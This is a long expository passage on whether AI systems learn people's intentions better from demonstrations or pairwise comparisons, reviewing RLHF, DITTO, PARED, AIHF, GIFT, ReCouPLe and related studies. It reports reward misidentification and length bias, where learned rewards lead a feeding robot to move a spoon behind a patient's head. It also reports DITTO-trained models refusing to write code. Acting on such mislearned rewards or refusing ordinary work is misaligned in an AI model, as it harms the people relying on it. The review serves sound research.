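The simulated judge already had a complete ranking of everything that could happen in the game, so this result is weaker support than it looks for the idea that demonstrations carry something comparisons lack. Without demonstrations, the agent never reached the situations where that ranking would have been useful. If an agent can't get out of the first room, every clip shows it failing there, and the judge's answers provide no information about the rest of the game. The demonstrations took the agent to situations worth asking the judge about, much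 as the adult's slipping hands gave Meltzoff's toddlers the idea of pulling the dumbbell apart. This is a large advantage in practice, but it comes from changing which options the judge sees.

Demonstrations could also hold an agent back. They worsened results in the racing game *Enduro*, probably because the tester played it relatively poorly. In *Breakout*, where players use a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the tester never tunnelled through to bounce the ball behind the wall. Some runs automatically counted the tester's clips as better than the agent's early ones, and this lowered the final score in *Breakout*. The tester was presumably trying to score as many points as possible, but their play showed only how well they managed to do so. A learner that treated that play as the standard would aim lower than the tester did.

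In some runs, the researchers also had people make the comparisons. This went badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, partly because the agent was very sensitive to errors in the answers, and partly because people marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalize. Those answers were mistakes judged by the score, but they may have accurately reflected what the people wanted to see. Experiments that measure success by a known score can't distinguish errors from preferences that differ from the score, so their results mainly show performance and only indirectly bear on intentions.

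### Teaching a backflip

People can recognise some behaviours that they would find almost impossible to demonstrate. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They couldn't easily demonstrate the movement because nobody has a body like the robot's, and it wasn't clear how to write a reward function for it. Instead, they compared pairs of short clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright.

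People taught an agent playing *Enduro* to drive level with the other cars by comparing about 1,300 pairs of clips. The game rewards overtaking, so the agent could only have learned this aim from their judgments.

Two years later, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) described a simulated agent that learned to backflip from one video of the movement and 350 annotations. The video showed another agent, which had learned to flip from a reward function that the researchers had written by hand, so they had to specify a backflip in a different way before they had a demonstration to use.

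The backflip is a clear case of comparisons conveying an intention when no human demonstration was available. It is weaker evidence of how much of that intention the robot learned. The reward model only had to favour movements that looked more like a flip, and the people judging knew from the start what they were looking for.

In the same work, results also depended heavily on what people compared and when. Single frames were much less useful than clips, and the researchers would have needed many more of them to get the same results. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing the table-tennis game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The early comparisons had captured only half of the aim. When comparisons continue during training, the judge can mark down such behaviour once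 it appears.

### What drivers do and what they want

Even a skilled demonstrator may not want a robot to do what they do. Palan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, who found that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do. The participants preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that.

This has at least two possible explanations. People may accept risks as drivers that they wouldn't accept as passengers. In that case, their driving is good evidence of what they intended as drivers, but a car that copies it will take risks they don't want as passengers. Alternatively, people may mean to drive cautiously and fail to notice that they don't. Their driving then doesn't match their intention, just as Anscombe's shopper has butter on the list but puts margarine in the basket. The finding that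 people liked the style they thought was theirs fits this second explanation better, though believing that one drives cautiously isn't quite the same as intending to.

Comparisons have an advantage under either explanation, because an engineer can ask people directly how they want the car to drive. A person watches two ways an autonomous car might merge and picks the one they would want, though their answer may change once they are sitting in the car.

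Attitudes to risk create a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people were consistently cautious or reckless, depending on what they stood to gain or lose, even when acting that way was worse for them. A robot that learns from such demonstrations has to decide whether the person wanted the risk or misjudged it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to separate a person's values from their mistakes.

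### Showing and doing

People also act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people carrying out a task with people trying to teach it. The teachers changed their behaviour in ways a mathematical model of teaching predicted, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning programs learned more from their demonstrations.

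Roboticists have studied the same thing from the robot's side. They call a movement legible if an observer can easily distinguish its goal from the alternatives. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* builds on work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), who planned robot-arm movements that bend away from the other possible goals. These movements are longer than direct ones, but an observer can tell sooner where the arm is going. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, people who worked with a legible robot felt more strongly that they were collaborating with it.

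The method for automated planners estimates how an observer would read a plan by giving each goal a ratio. The ratio is the lowest cost of reaching that goal divided by the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the actions seen so far. A ratio of 1 means the actions added no unnecessary cost. The probability of each goal is proportional to exp(ratio / temperature), where a lower temperature means the observer expects less unnecessary cost.

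Suppose a kitchen has a main door and a side door. The desk and the sofa are both 10 steps away through the main door, but through the side door the desk is 12 steps away and the sofa is 16. If someone uses the main door, the ratio of the shortest route to the route taken is 1 for both goals, so the observer stays at even odds. If they use the side door, the ratio is 10/12 for the desk and 10/16 for the sofa. With a temperature of 0.1, the probability that they are heading for the desk rises to 89 percent.

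Someone who only wants to drink their coffee at the desk will use the main door, but if they also want an observer to know where they are going, they have a reason to take two extra steps and use the side door. Tests on standard planning problems showed the same trade-off between legibility and efficiency, though in some problems the plan could not be made much clearer. The demonstrator also needs to know what the observer believes, because using the side door will mislead an observer who thinks it is a short cut to the sofa.

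A person demonstrating a task intends to inform the observer as well as to do the task. For example, they might go through a side door partly to show someone something, a reason they wouldn't have if nobody were watching. A robot that copied the route would take two unnecessary steps on every trip.

The learner therefore needs the right assumption about whether the person is teaching or just doing a task. A learner that assumes teaching predicts that a person heading for the desk will use the side door 90 percent of the time, and that a person heading for the sofa will always use the main door. If the person is in fact just fetching coffee and takes the main door to the desk, this learner gives the desk a probability of only 9 percent. The opposite mistake is less harmful here. A learner that assumes ordinary behaviour and sees a teacher use the side door still gives the desk a probability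 of 89 percent.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove more generally that when a robot might be wrong about whether a person is teaching, it is safer to assume they are not. This limits how much a robot can gain from the extra information in a deliberate demonstration.

People teach through comparisons too. Ibarz and colleagues found that people comparing clips of Atari games preferred those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward the movement itself, so agents got stuck repeating it. In earlier experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the same habit had helped. People watching *Enduro* rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score. Ibarz and colleagues had told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the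 contractors' answers suggest that they tried to coach the agent anyway.

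## Written demonstrations and ranked answers in language models

For language models, demonstrations and comparisons are usually both data about finished outputs, because an expert's written answer doesn't show the work behind it.

### What a finished text leaves out

In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the keystrokes of ten graduate students writing five computer science papers over four months. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. They also wrote notes to themselves in the source files, such as the main point of a planned paragraph, and these notes don't appear in the finished papers.

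Annotators labelled each edit with one of 15 intentions, such as making a sentence clearer or planning a new section. On a sample of 1,000 edits, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The labels show what the annotators thought each edit was for, so someone still had to interpret even a complete record of the typing. That record also left out any planning the students did on paper or in other documents.

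OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 0.41 out of 1 at predicting the writers' next intention from the text so far, while a much smaller model trained on the recordings scored 0.64. Le and colleagues also trained a small model to make edits the way the students had. It alternated between drafting and revising more as people do, but it didn't gain the judgement behind those steps, and all three human judges rated the untrained version higher for fluency and coherence.

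A finished text can reveal a lot about what its writer intended. The greeting and vocabulary of an email suggest who the writer expected to read it and how formal they meant to be. Omissions are harder to interpret. If a student asks a professor for an extension without giving an excuse, they may have decided against giving one or never thought of it. A reader will only notice the missing excuse if they have another version in mind, such as the email a language model would have written by default.

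### Edits and screen recordings

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit can serve as three kinds of data. Suppose a language model drafts an email, and the user shortens the greeting before sending it. A learner can treat the edited email as a demonstration, treat it as the winner of a comparison with the draft, or use the amount of editing as a penalty.

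The first two readings differ in what they assume about the parts the user left unchanged. If the user was in a hurry and kept a stiff closing line, a learner that imitates the edited email will learn to write stiff closing lines. Comparing the two versions gives no evidence about the closing line, because the line appears in both.

Misra and colleagues tested this with language models playing the users. Each simulated user had a written list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Thorough users edited drafts to satisfy the whole list, and partial users picked only some of the items each time. To learn from the edits as comparisons, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives each answer the score

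score = weight × log(probability under the model in training / probability under a fixed earlier model)

and applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the difference between two scores. Suppose the weight is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the edited email and halved that of the draft. The predicted chance that the user prefers the edited email is then 80 percent.

The table shows how much a thorough user needed to edit the trained models' replies, relative to each reply's length. Lower numbers are better.

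| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, training the model to imitate users' edits worked well when users had fixed everything they disliked, but barely helped when they hadn't. Using the edits as comparisons worked better than imitation when the edits were partial, and for emails it worked better however thorough they were. But with thorough edits to summaries, comparisons made the model worse than no training. So the same edit can be more useful as a demonstration or as a comparison, depending on the task and how fully the edit reflects what the user wanted. These users were simulated,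 and real users may not edit as consistently.

Other researchers record much more of what people do at a computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots into statements about a user's beliefs and preferences, with a confidence level for each. It can infer from a message thread with a friend that someone is preparing for a wedding. In *Deep Personalization* (2026), a model receives screenshots in chronological order and describes what is happening and the user's immediate goal.

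These systems still have to infer the intention. The instructions to the model in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) distinguish what users do, "which can be observed", from what they think or feel, "which can only be inferred". *TraceMind* (2026) cautions that easily collected records, such as scrolling, copying and time spent on a page, are indirect and ambiguous evidence of a user's state of mind. For example, someone who stays on a page for five minutes may be reading closely or may be away from the screen.

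### The InstructGPT sequence

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, helped to establish the usual order of training, with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations first and RLHF afterwards.

Training on demonstrations first affects which answers people later rank. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, and ranking such responses gives little information about what a good answer would be. In the Atari experiments, demonstrations similarly brought the agent to situations worth asking a judge about.

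Developers usually pool rankings from many people, and the pooled result may not match what any of them wants. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores fits all three majorities. Pooled demonstrations mix people's aims too, so this is a reason to learn from one person at a time with either kind of data.

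### Four emails or five hundred comparisons

One person can't easily provide the thousands of examples that ordinary training uses. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations.

DITTO first briefly fine-tunes a language model on the person's demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes that the person would prefer the demonstration to each of them. Seven demonstrations, with ten model answers to each prompt, give 70 comparisons without the person judging anything. DITTO trains the model on these comparisons with DPO, has it write new answers, and repeats the process.

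It also keeps the answers from earlier rounds, and assumes that the model improves each time. This gives the ranking

demonstrations > latest answers > earlier answers > first answers

In each batch of training data, 70 percent of the pairs compare a demonstration with one of the latest answers, 20 percent compare a demonstration with an older answer, and 10 percent compare a newer answer with an older one. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that improvement is not guaranteed in every round, though they usually saw it.

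Comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers helps the model learn what a person leaves out. Suppose the model often writes "I hope this message finds you well" and the person never does. Fine-tuning only makes the person's own sentences more probable, but DITTO also makes the model's stock phrase less probable. DITTO's average win rate fell from 70.1 to 57.3 percent when the researchers generated all the model's answers at the start instead of in every round.

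The researchers first tested whether DITTO could learn to write like a particular author. They took seven texts by each of 20 authors. Ten of these authors had written emails and blog posts, and the other ten had written news articles. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, separately for each author. GPT-4 then compared pairs of texts generated by different methods and picked the one closer to something the author had written. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons each method won.

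| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4 with the author's texts in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Mistral with supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Mistral with DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

DITTO had the highest average on both sets, although its lead over GPT-4 with examples wasn't statistically significant for emails and blog posts. But this test measures how closely a model writes like someone, which can differ from doing what that person wants. If a journalist overuses a phrase and wishes they didn't, a model that copies the phrase scores higher.

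In the next test, sixteen participants, many of them PhD students used to writing prompts, each chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, and the researchers used the other two tasks for testing. Each person then made 20 comparisons between emails without knowing which method had produced each one.

Each method appeared in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 68.8 percent of its comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning won 55.5 percent. GPT-4 won 51.6 percent with the person's emails in its prompt, 46.9 percent with a prompt that the person had written and refined, and 27.3 percent with neither. DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

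The result for people's own prompts is striking because these participants had practice telling a model what they wanted. Apparently their emails conveyed things they hadn't managed to put into instructions. However, participants could start their demonstrations from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed a little under half of it. Some of the wording was therefore GPT-4's, and the participants had only accepted it. The researchers also used comparisons to find out which emails people wanted, so they assumed that comparisons can show whether a model has learned what someone wants.

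Shaikh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of data directly. One of them wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of emails from Mistral. Training on the 500 comparisons brought the model no closer to DITTO's results from the four demonstrations. When the emails came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the comparisons helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500.

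This is the strongest evidence in language modelling for the modest claim. If someone needs 20 seconds to read two emails and choose one, 500 comparisons take nearly three hours, and most people could write four emails in much less time. But the data came from one person, who had helped develop DITTO and had ideal emails in mind before judging any pairs. The researchers scored the result on only 20 pairs at a time.

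The experiment gives the strong claim little support, because DITTO itself learns from comparisons. Most of its comparisons include an email the person wrote, whereas the 500 pairs contained only Mistral's emails. If every option is far from what someone wants, their choices reveal little about what that is. The same 500 judgements might have taught the model much more if some of the options had resembled the person's own writing.

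DITTO can also overgeneralize from a few examples. After training, some models refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." A person who demonstrates four emails does not intend to stop the model from programming. The researchers solved this by switching off the trained part of the model for other tasks.

### A reward learned from another model's answers

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that, unlike DITTO, produces a separate reward function that people can examine. PARED describes each answer with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the answer's length, and how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics.

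PARED then trains a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using these eight numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is

reward = log(estimated chance that the answer is a demonstration)

so an answer with a 90 percent chance gets −0.11 and one with a 50 percent chance gets −0.69. Further training makes high-reward answers more likely. As the model changes, PARED retrains the classifier on its recent answers. Anyone can read the classifier's weights to see which features it rewards.

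The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult readers and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, and a Google model judged its answers against those of the original version. The percentages exclude ties.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 73.8% |
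| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that imitation had not extracted. Directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so it helped to learn from the demonstrations how to combine the features. But with Gemma, a small Google model, rewarding the two scores directly raised the win rate from 50.1 to 75.9 percent, while PARED raised it to 61.8 percent.

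The researchers built the comparisons for DPO from the same demonstrations, by pairing each one with an answer from the model and marking the demonstration as better. The table therefore compares two ways of learning from demonstrations, and the 82.0 percent for DPO is not a result for human preferences. The 95 percent ranges for the two methods overlap slightly, at 78.9 to 84.7 for DPO and 83.0 to 88.2 for PARED.

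Because the weights were readable, the researchers could see that a classifier trained once and left unchanged gave extra reward to long answers. The model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. When the classifier was retrained, the average stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without retraining. Length had helped to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's early answers, but the people who wrote the demonstrations had not been trying to make them long.

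It is harder to say whose intention the model learned, because GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, following one set of instructions for adults and a stricter set for children. The instructions express the researchers' intention, but the answers also reflect GPT-5.1's own habits of wording, length and caution. A classifier that separates GPT-5.1's answers from Qwen's cannot distinguish the differences the researchers asked for from the others. Wiliński and colleagues note that they used a frontier model's answers instead of human data. Their result therefore shows that a reward function can improve on imitation, but not that it recovers what a human expert meant.

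### One formula for both kinds of data

Zeng and colleagues describe a method, first proposed in 2024, that learns one reward function from demonstrations and comparisons together. It is called Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, or AIHF. It looks for the scores that make both kinds of data as probable as possible:

total = a × log(probability of the demonstrations) + b × log(probability of the comparisons)

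where a and b control how much each kind of data counts. If a is zero, this is the usual way to train a reward model. For comparisons, the probability comes from the Bradley-Terry rule. For demonstrations, the chance that a person writes a given answer is proportional to

starting model's probability of the answer × exp(score)

Suppose a language model is drafting a student's message to a professor. The starting model writes a short apology 20 percent of the time, a long formal letter 50 percent of the time and a curt excuse 30 percent of the time. Someone demonstrates the short apology and, in a separate comparison, prefers it to the curt excuse. One candidate reward function gives 2 points to the apology and 0 to the others. Another also gives 2 points to the formal letter.

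Both candidates give the comparison a probability of 88 percent, so it can't distinguish between them. But the first predicts that the person will write the apology 65 percent of the time, and the second only 27 percent, because it predicts that the person would often write the formal letter instead. A learner that starts with even odds should therefore give the first candidate a probability of 71 percent after seeing the demonstration. The demonstration is evidence about the formal letter because the person chose from a larger set of options that included it. A comparison between the apology and the formal letter would also provide this evidence.

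The formula assumes that people write like the starting model, except where they want something different. Someone who, out of habit, never writes long letters will therefore look like someone who dislikes them.

No program can add up this product for every possible answer, so AIHF has the model write some answers and adjusts the scores so that the demonstrations score higher than the model's answers. It also uses the human comparisons, then trains the language model on the new scores and repeats the process. Like DITTO and PARED, AIHF learns from a demonstration by contrasting it with an answer the model wrote. A person could make the same comparisons by hand, but only after someone had written the good answer.

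In one test, a reward model trained with AIHF, which combines demonstrations and comparisons, picked the better of two answers 72.6 percent of the time, against 71.2 percent for one trained on comparisons alone. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2 to 76.8 percent. AIHF also had more data, which could explain some of the improvement. A language model generated the demonstrations and GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so neither dataset came directly from people.

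### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Researchers also use pairwise comparisons to find out what language models themselves seem to value. They ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and they use its choices to fit a score to each outcome. If these scores described what the model aims at, the model should work harder when a high-scoring outcome depends on its work.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. The models chose between outcomes that included political policies and saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality. Their choices were consistent, and scores fitted to them correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if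 its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

Three language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent range of 48.7 to 53.6. The prize made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

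The models could vary the quality of their work, and the judges could tell. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the entry won 76.8 percent of the time. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached. The main result didn't change when the models reasoned before writing essays or when the gaps between the outcomes' scores were larger. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and a model might treat an imaginary sponsor's promise as irrelevant to the task.

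Someone who intends an outcome normally acts to bring it about, as Bratman's account of planning requires. These models ranked outcomes consistently but worked no harder for the ones they ranked highly, so their comparisons are poor evidence of anything like intention. The finding doesn't carry over to people, who often work harder for things they prefer. It doesn't favour demonstrations either, because a learner given the finished essays as demonstrations couldn't have told which prize the model preferred.

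## Whether either kind of data shows a person's reasons

A robot that has learned from a person to carry coffee the long way across a room will eventually have to carry something else, or cross a room with different things in it. The right route then depends on why the person took the long way. If the short way passes over a laptop and a patch of wet floor, the person may have been avoiding laptops, keeping liquids away from electronics, or avoiding the wet floor.

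If each of the three reasons takes 2.5 points off the short way, as the laptop did in the original example, all three fit the person's trips and choices between films equally well, and repeating the trips or choices doesn't help tell the reasons apart. But the reasons lead to different routes once the scene changes.

| New scene | Avoid laptops | Keep liquids from electronics | Avoid the wet floor |
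|---|---|---|---|
| Dry notebook to carry, laptop on the table, dry floor | Long way | Short way | Short way |
| Coffee to carry, tablet on the table, dry floor | Short way | Long way | Short way |
| Coffee to carry, empty table, wet floor | Short way | Short way | Long way |

With the rationality parameter at 1, seeing the person take the long way around the tablet raises the probability that they are protecting electronics, from 33 to 67 percent. If the person instead chose a film of that trip over a film of the short route, the evidence would be equally good. Varied scenes help with both demonstrations and comparisons, as they do in the theorems about several environments, but someone has to think of including a tablet in one of the scenes.

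### Cues that happen to fit

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. A program that had the true reward function made the comparisons, so human error played no part. The researchers then tested each reward model on new comparisons and trained a robot to maximise that model's scores.

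| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the reward model learned the wrong measure of distance. Suppose a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth counts as +10, a spoon at the mouth as 0, and a spoon 10 centimetres behind it as −10. The robot should bring this number close to zero. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so rewarding a lower number fitted them just as well. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and the reward model scored this at 277 points on average, against 124 for feeding the patient properly.

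High accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal which reward models would lead to bad behaviour, because those comparisons came from the same sort of scene as the training data. Some reward models that predicted 99.5 percent of comparisons correctly led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5 percent.

The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because fast movement was slightly correlated with success. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed measurements unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speed. This fix requires someone to already know which measurements matter. In the scratching task, removing the irrelevant measurements and keeping every relevant one wasn't enough. The robot improved only when the researchers added a ready-made signal for whether it had scratched the itch.

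Reward models for language have similar faults. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that they often give longer answers higher scores even when those answers are no more helpful, while *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores in mathematics. A reward model can learn to reward or penalise length, depending on the data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained a reward model after swapping half the labels at random, which left no information about quality. Its scores still tended to rise with length (rank correlation 0.39).

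Learning from demonstrations doesn't avoid the problem. PARED's classifier came to reward length. Tien and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding that programs imitating experts can perform worse when given more information, because they can pick up more irrelevant cues.

### From a paintbrush to art supplies

Amin and colleagues developed a method, GIFT, to try to recover the reason behind a demonstration. Suppose a robot learns a reward function from someone packing a paintbrush for an art class. The function has no sensible score for modelling clay, which wasn't in the training data.

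GIFT gives a language model, GPT-4o, the person's demonstrations along with ordinary paths, such as the shortest one. Both are described by named measurements, such as how close a mug is to a laptop at each moment. GPT-4o proposes three motives that would explain how the demonstrations differ from the ordinary paths, ranks them by likelihood, and then groups the objects by what they have in common. When new objects appear, it matches each one to a training object that served the same purpose or marks it as irrelevant. For example, if the motive is packing art supplies, it matches clay to a paintbrush, and the robot can use its old reward function without further training.

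Amin and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two trajectories a person would prefer, on four tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. GIFT did 20 percent better than the next best method on the tasks of packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7 percent better on placing a mug and sweeping paper away from a spill. Methods that matched objects by appearance or by name made predictable mistakes, such as matching a broomstick to a paintbrush because they look a bit alike, or a toothbrush to a paintbrush because their names are similar.

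It is less clear how much of the motive came from the demonstrations. The same language model did worse when it matched the objects without first inferring a motive, and it often missed objects that mattered. The demonstrations therefore contributed something, since common sense alone doesn't show whether the person is grouping a paintbrush with a pencil as an art supply or with a screwdriver as a metal object.

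But the demonstrations can't have determined how general the motive was. For the original coffee trip,

odds after the trip = odds before the trip × (chance of the trip if protecting electronics / chance of the trip if avoiding laptops)

and the fraction is 1. If the language model treats protecting electronics as nine times as common a motive as avoiding laptops, it should give odds of nine to one after the trip, just as it would have before. The preference for the broader motive comes entirely from what the model learned elsewhere.

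The motives GIFT infers are general partly because of its instructions. Amin and colleagues told the language model to "focus on their categories" instead of naming particular objects, and gave the example of keeping sharp objects away from fruit instead of scalpels away from peaches. The true motives in their tests were also all about categories. If someone avoided one laptop because its owner is touchy about it, GIFT would probably infer a concern for electronics in general. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the motives the language model infers can vary unpredictably in how abstract they are.

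The objection is to crediting the demonstration with all of the intent that GIFT recovers, not to using background knowledge, which people rely on in the same way. A language model could apply the same knowledge to a pair of films and a note of which one the person preferred.

### Saying what matters

A robot can also get the missing information from the person. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations with short instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A robot arm carried a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers described the scene. A language model read the instruction and marked which numbers mattered. During training, the program changed the other numbers at random and penalised the reward function if its score changed.

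In simulation, a method that used the instructions without this step needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. The demonstrations could also clarify the instructions. When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", the language model inferred what the person meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and was right 76.4 percent of the time.

An instruction to stay away from the laptop rules out the wet floor as the reason for the detour, but it doesn't show whether the person dislikes laptops or worries about spilling liquid on one. Only an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", such as "because coffee would ruin it", would show which reason the person had.

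*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that attaches a short written reason to each comparison. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for some toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward function that favours red fits all the answers but fails when the large box is blue.

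ReCouPLe turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a language model turns the reason into another list of the same length. The second list defines a direction, which lets the program split the clip's score:

score = part along the reason's direction + remainder

Training adjusts how the program describes clips until the part of the description along the reason predicts the person's choices by itself. The strict version of the method also pushes the rest of the description to be the same for both clips. A looser version lets the rest differ, but pushes the part along the reason to account for more of the preference.

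Suppose one number stands for a box's size and another for its redness, and the score is their sum. A large red box gets 2 + 1 = 3 and a small blue one gets 1 + 0 = 1. Ordinary training can stop there, although half of the gap comes from colour. With the colours swapped, both boxes get 2. If the reason for the preference is that the box is larger, redness is not part of that reason, and training removes its effect on the score. The large box then gets 2 and the small one gets 1, whatever their colours.

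This example assumes that the program already has a number for size, but it starts with no link between the word "larger" and anything in the clips. Trained on a single task, it could satisfy the training rule by treating "larger" as a word for red. The experiments reduced this risk by combining tasks. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, so size was the feature that matched "larger" in both tasks.

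The researchers then swapped the colours. Reward models trained on comparisons from both tasks predicted 60 percent of the picking preferences and 82 percent of the placing ones. With reasons, the strict version of ReCouPLe predicted 82 and 94 percent. It did almost as well, at 78 and 94 percent, when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. With camera images instead of measurements, the reward model trained on ordinary comparisons predicted 17 percent of the picking preferences, much worse than a coin toss, because it relied on colour. ReCouPLe raised this to 71 percent with two tasks and 96 percent with four. But with measurements and four tasks, ReCouPLe predicted 86 percent of preferences about pulling a cube, compared with 91 percent without reasons.

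Reasons also helped modestly with a new task. After training on three tasks (pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall and lifting it over a wall), the strict version correctly predicted 66 percent of preferences about lifting a puck with no wall. Training on ordinary comparisons gave 55 percent, and guessing would give 50.

A program, not a person, wrote all of these reasons. For every comparison of cubes, it wrote "the cube is larger", which was always true. For the puck tasks, it usually named something that had favoured the winning clip. The results therefore show what a learner can gain from accurate reasons, but not whether people would supply them.

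### Letting people correct the inference

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) involved people. It gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most of us would guess that the student liked the small classes, and nobody would guess that they chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. An ordinary reward model lacks this common sense, so it can attribute the choice to any difference between the options.

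The method prompts a language model for reasons someone might choose each option in many pairs, then condenses the answers into a short list of factors. For films, these included emotional depth and humour. The learner uses a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each factor. It can also put its guesses into words, such as "this person loves highly emotional films", and let the person correct them.

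In two experiments, 450 people made 20 choices each about moral dilemmas, and 449 did the same for films. Some people saw three of the learner's guesses after each choice. One group could keep or delete each guess, and another could change its strength on a scale from wanting to skip something to loving it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the learner hadn't seen.

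| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named factors instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named factors, plus keeping or deleting guesses | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Named factors, plus changing the strength of guesses | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from the language model's list of plausible reasons, before anyone had commented on their own reasons. This supports the suspicion that much of GIFT's apparent insight into a person is general knowledge of what people tend to care about. Corrections from the person helped most after only a few choices, when the learner had little other information.

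Deleting guesses about films didn't improve the predictions, but people clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that took their corrections into account. Perhaps people prefer a description they helped write, or perhaps the summary describes the films they would like to enjoy. Either way, someone can prefer an account of their tastes that doesn't predict their choices any better.

### Whether people know their own reasons

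Psychologists have long doubted people's explanations of their own judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In its best-known experiment, which Wu summarises, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist.

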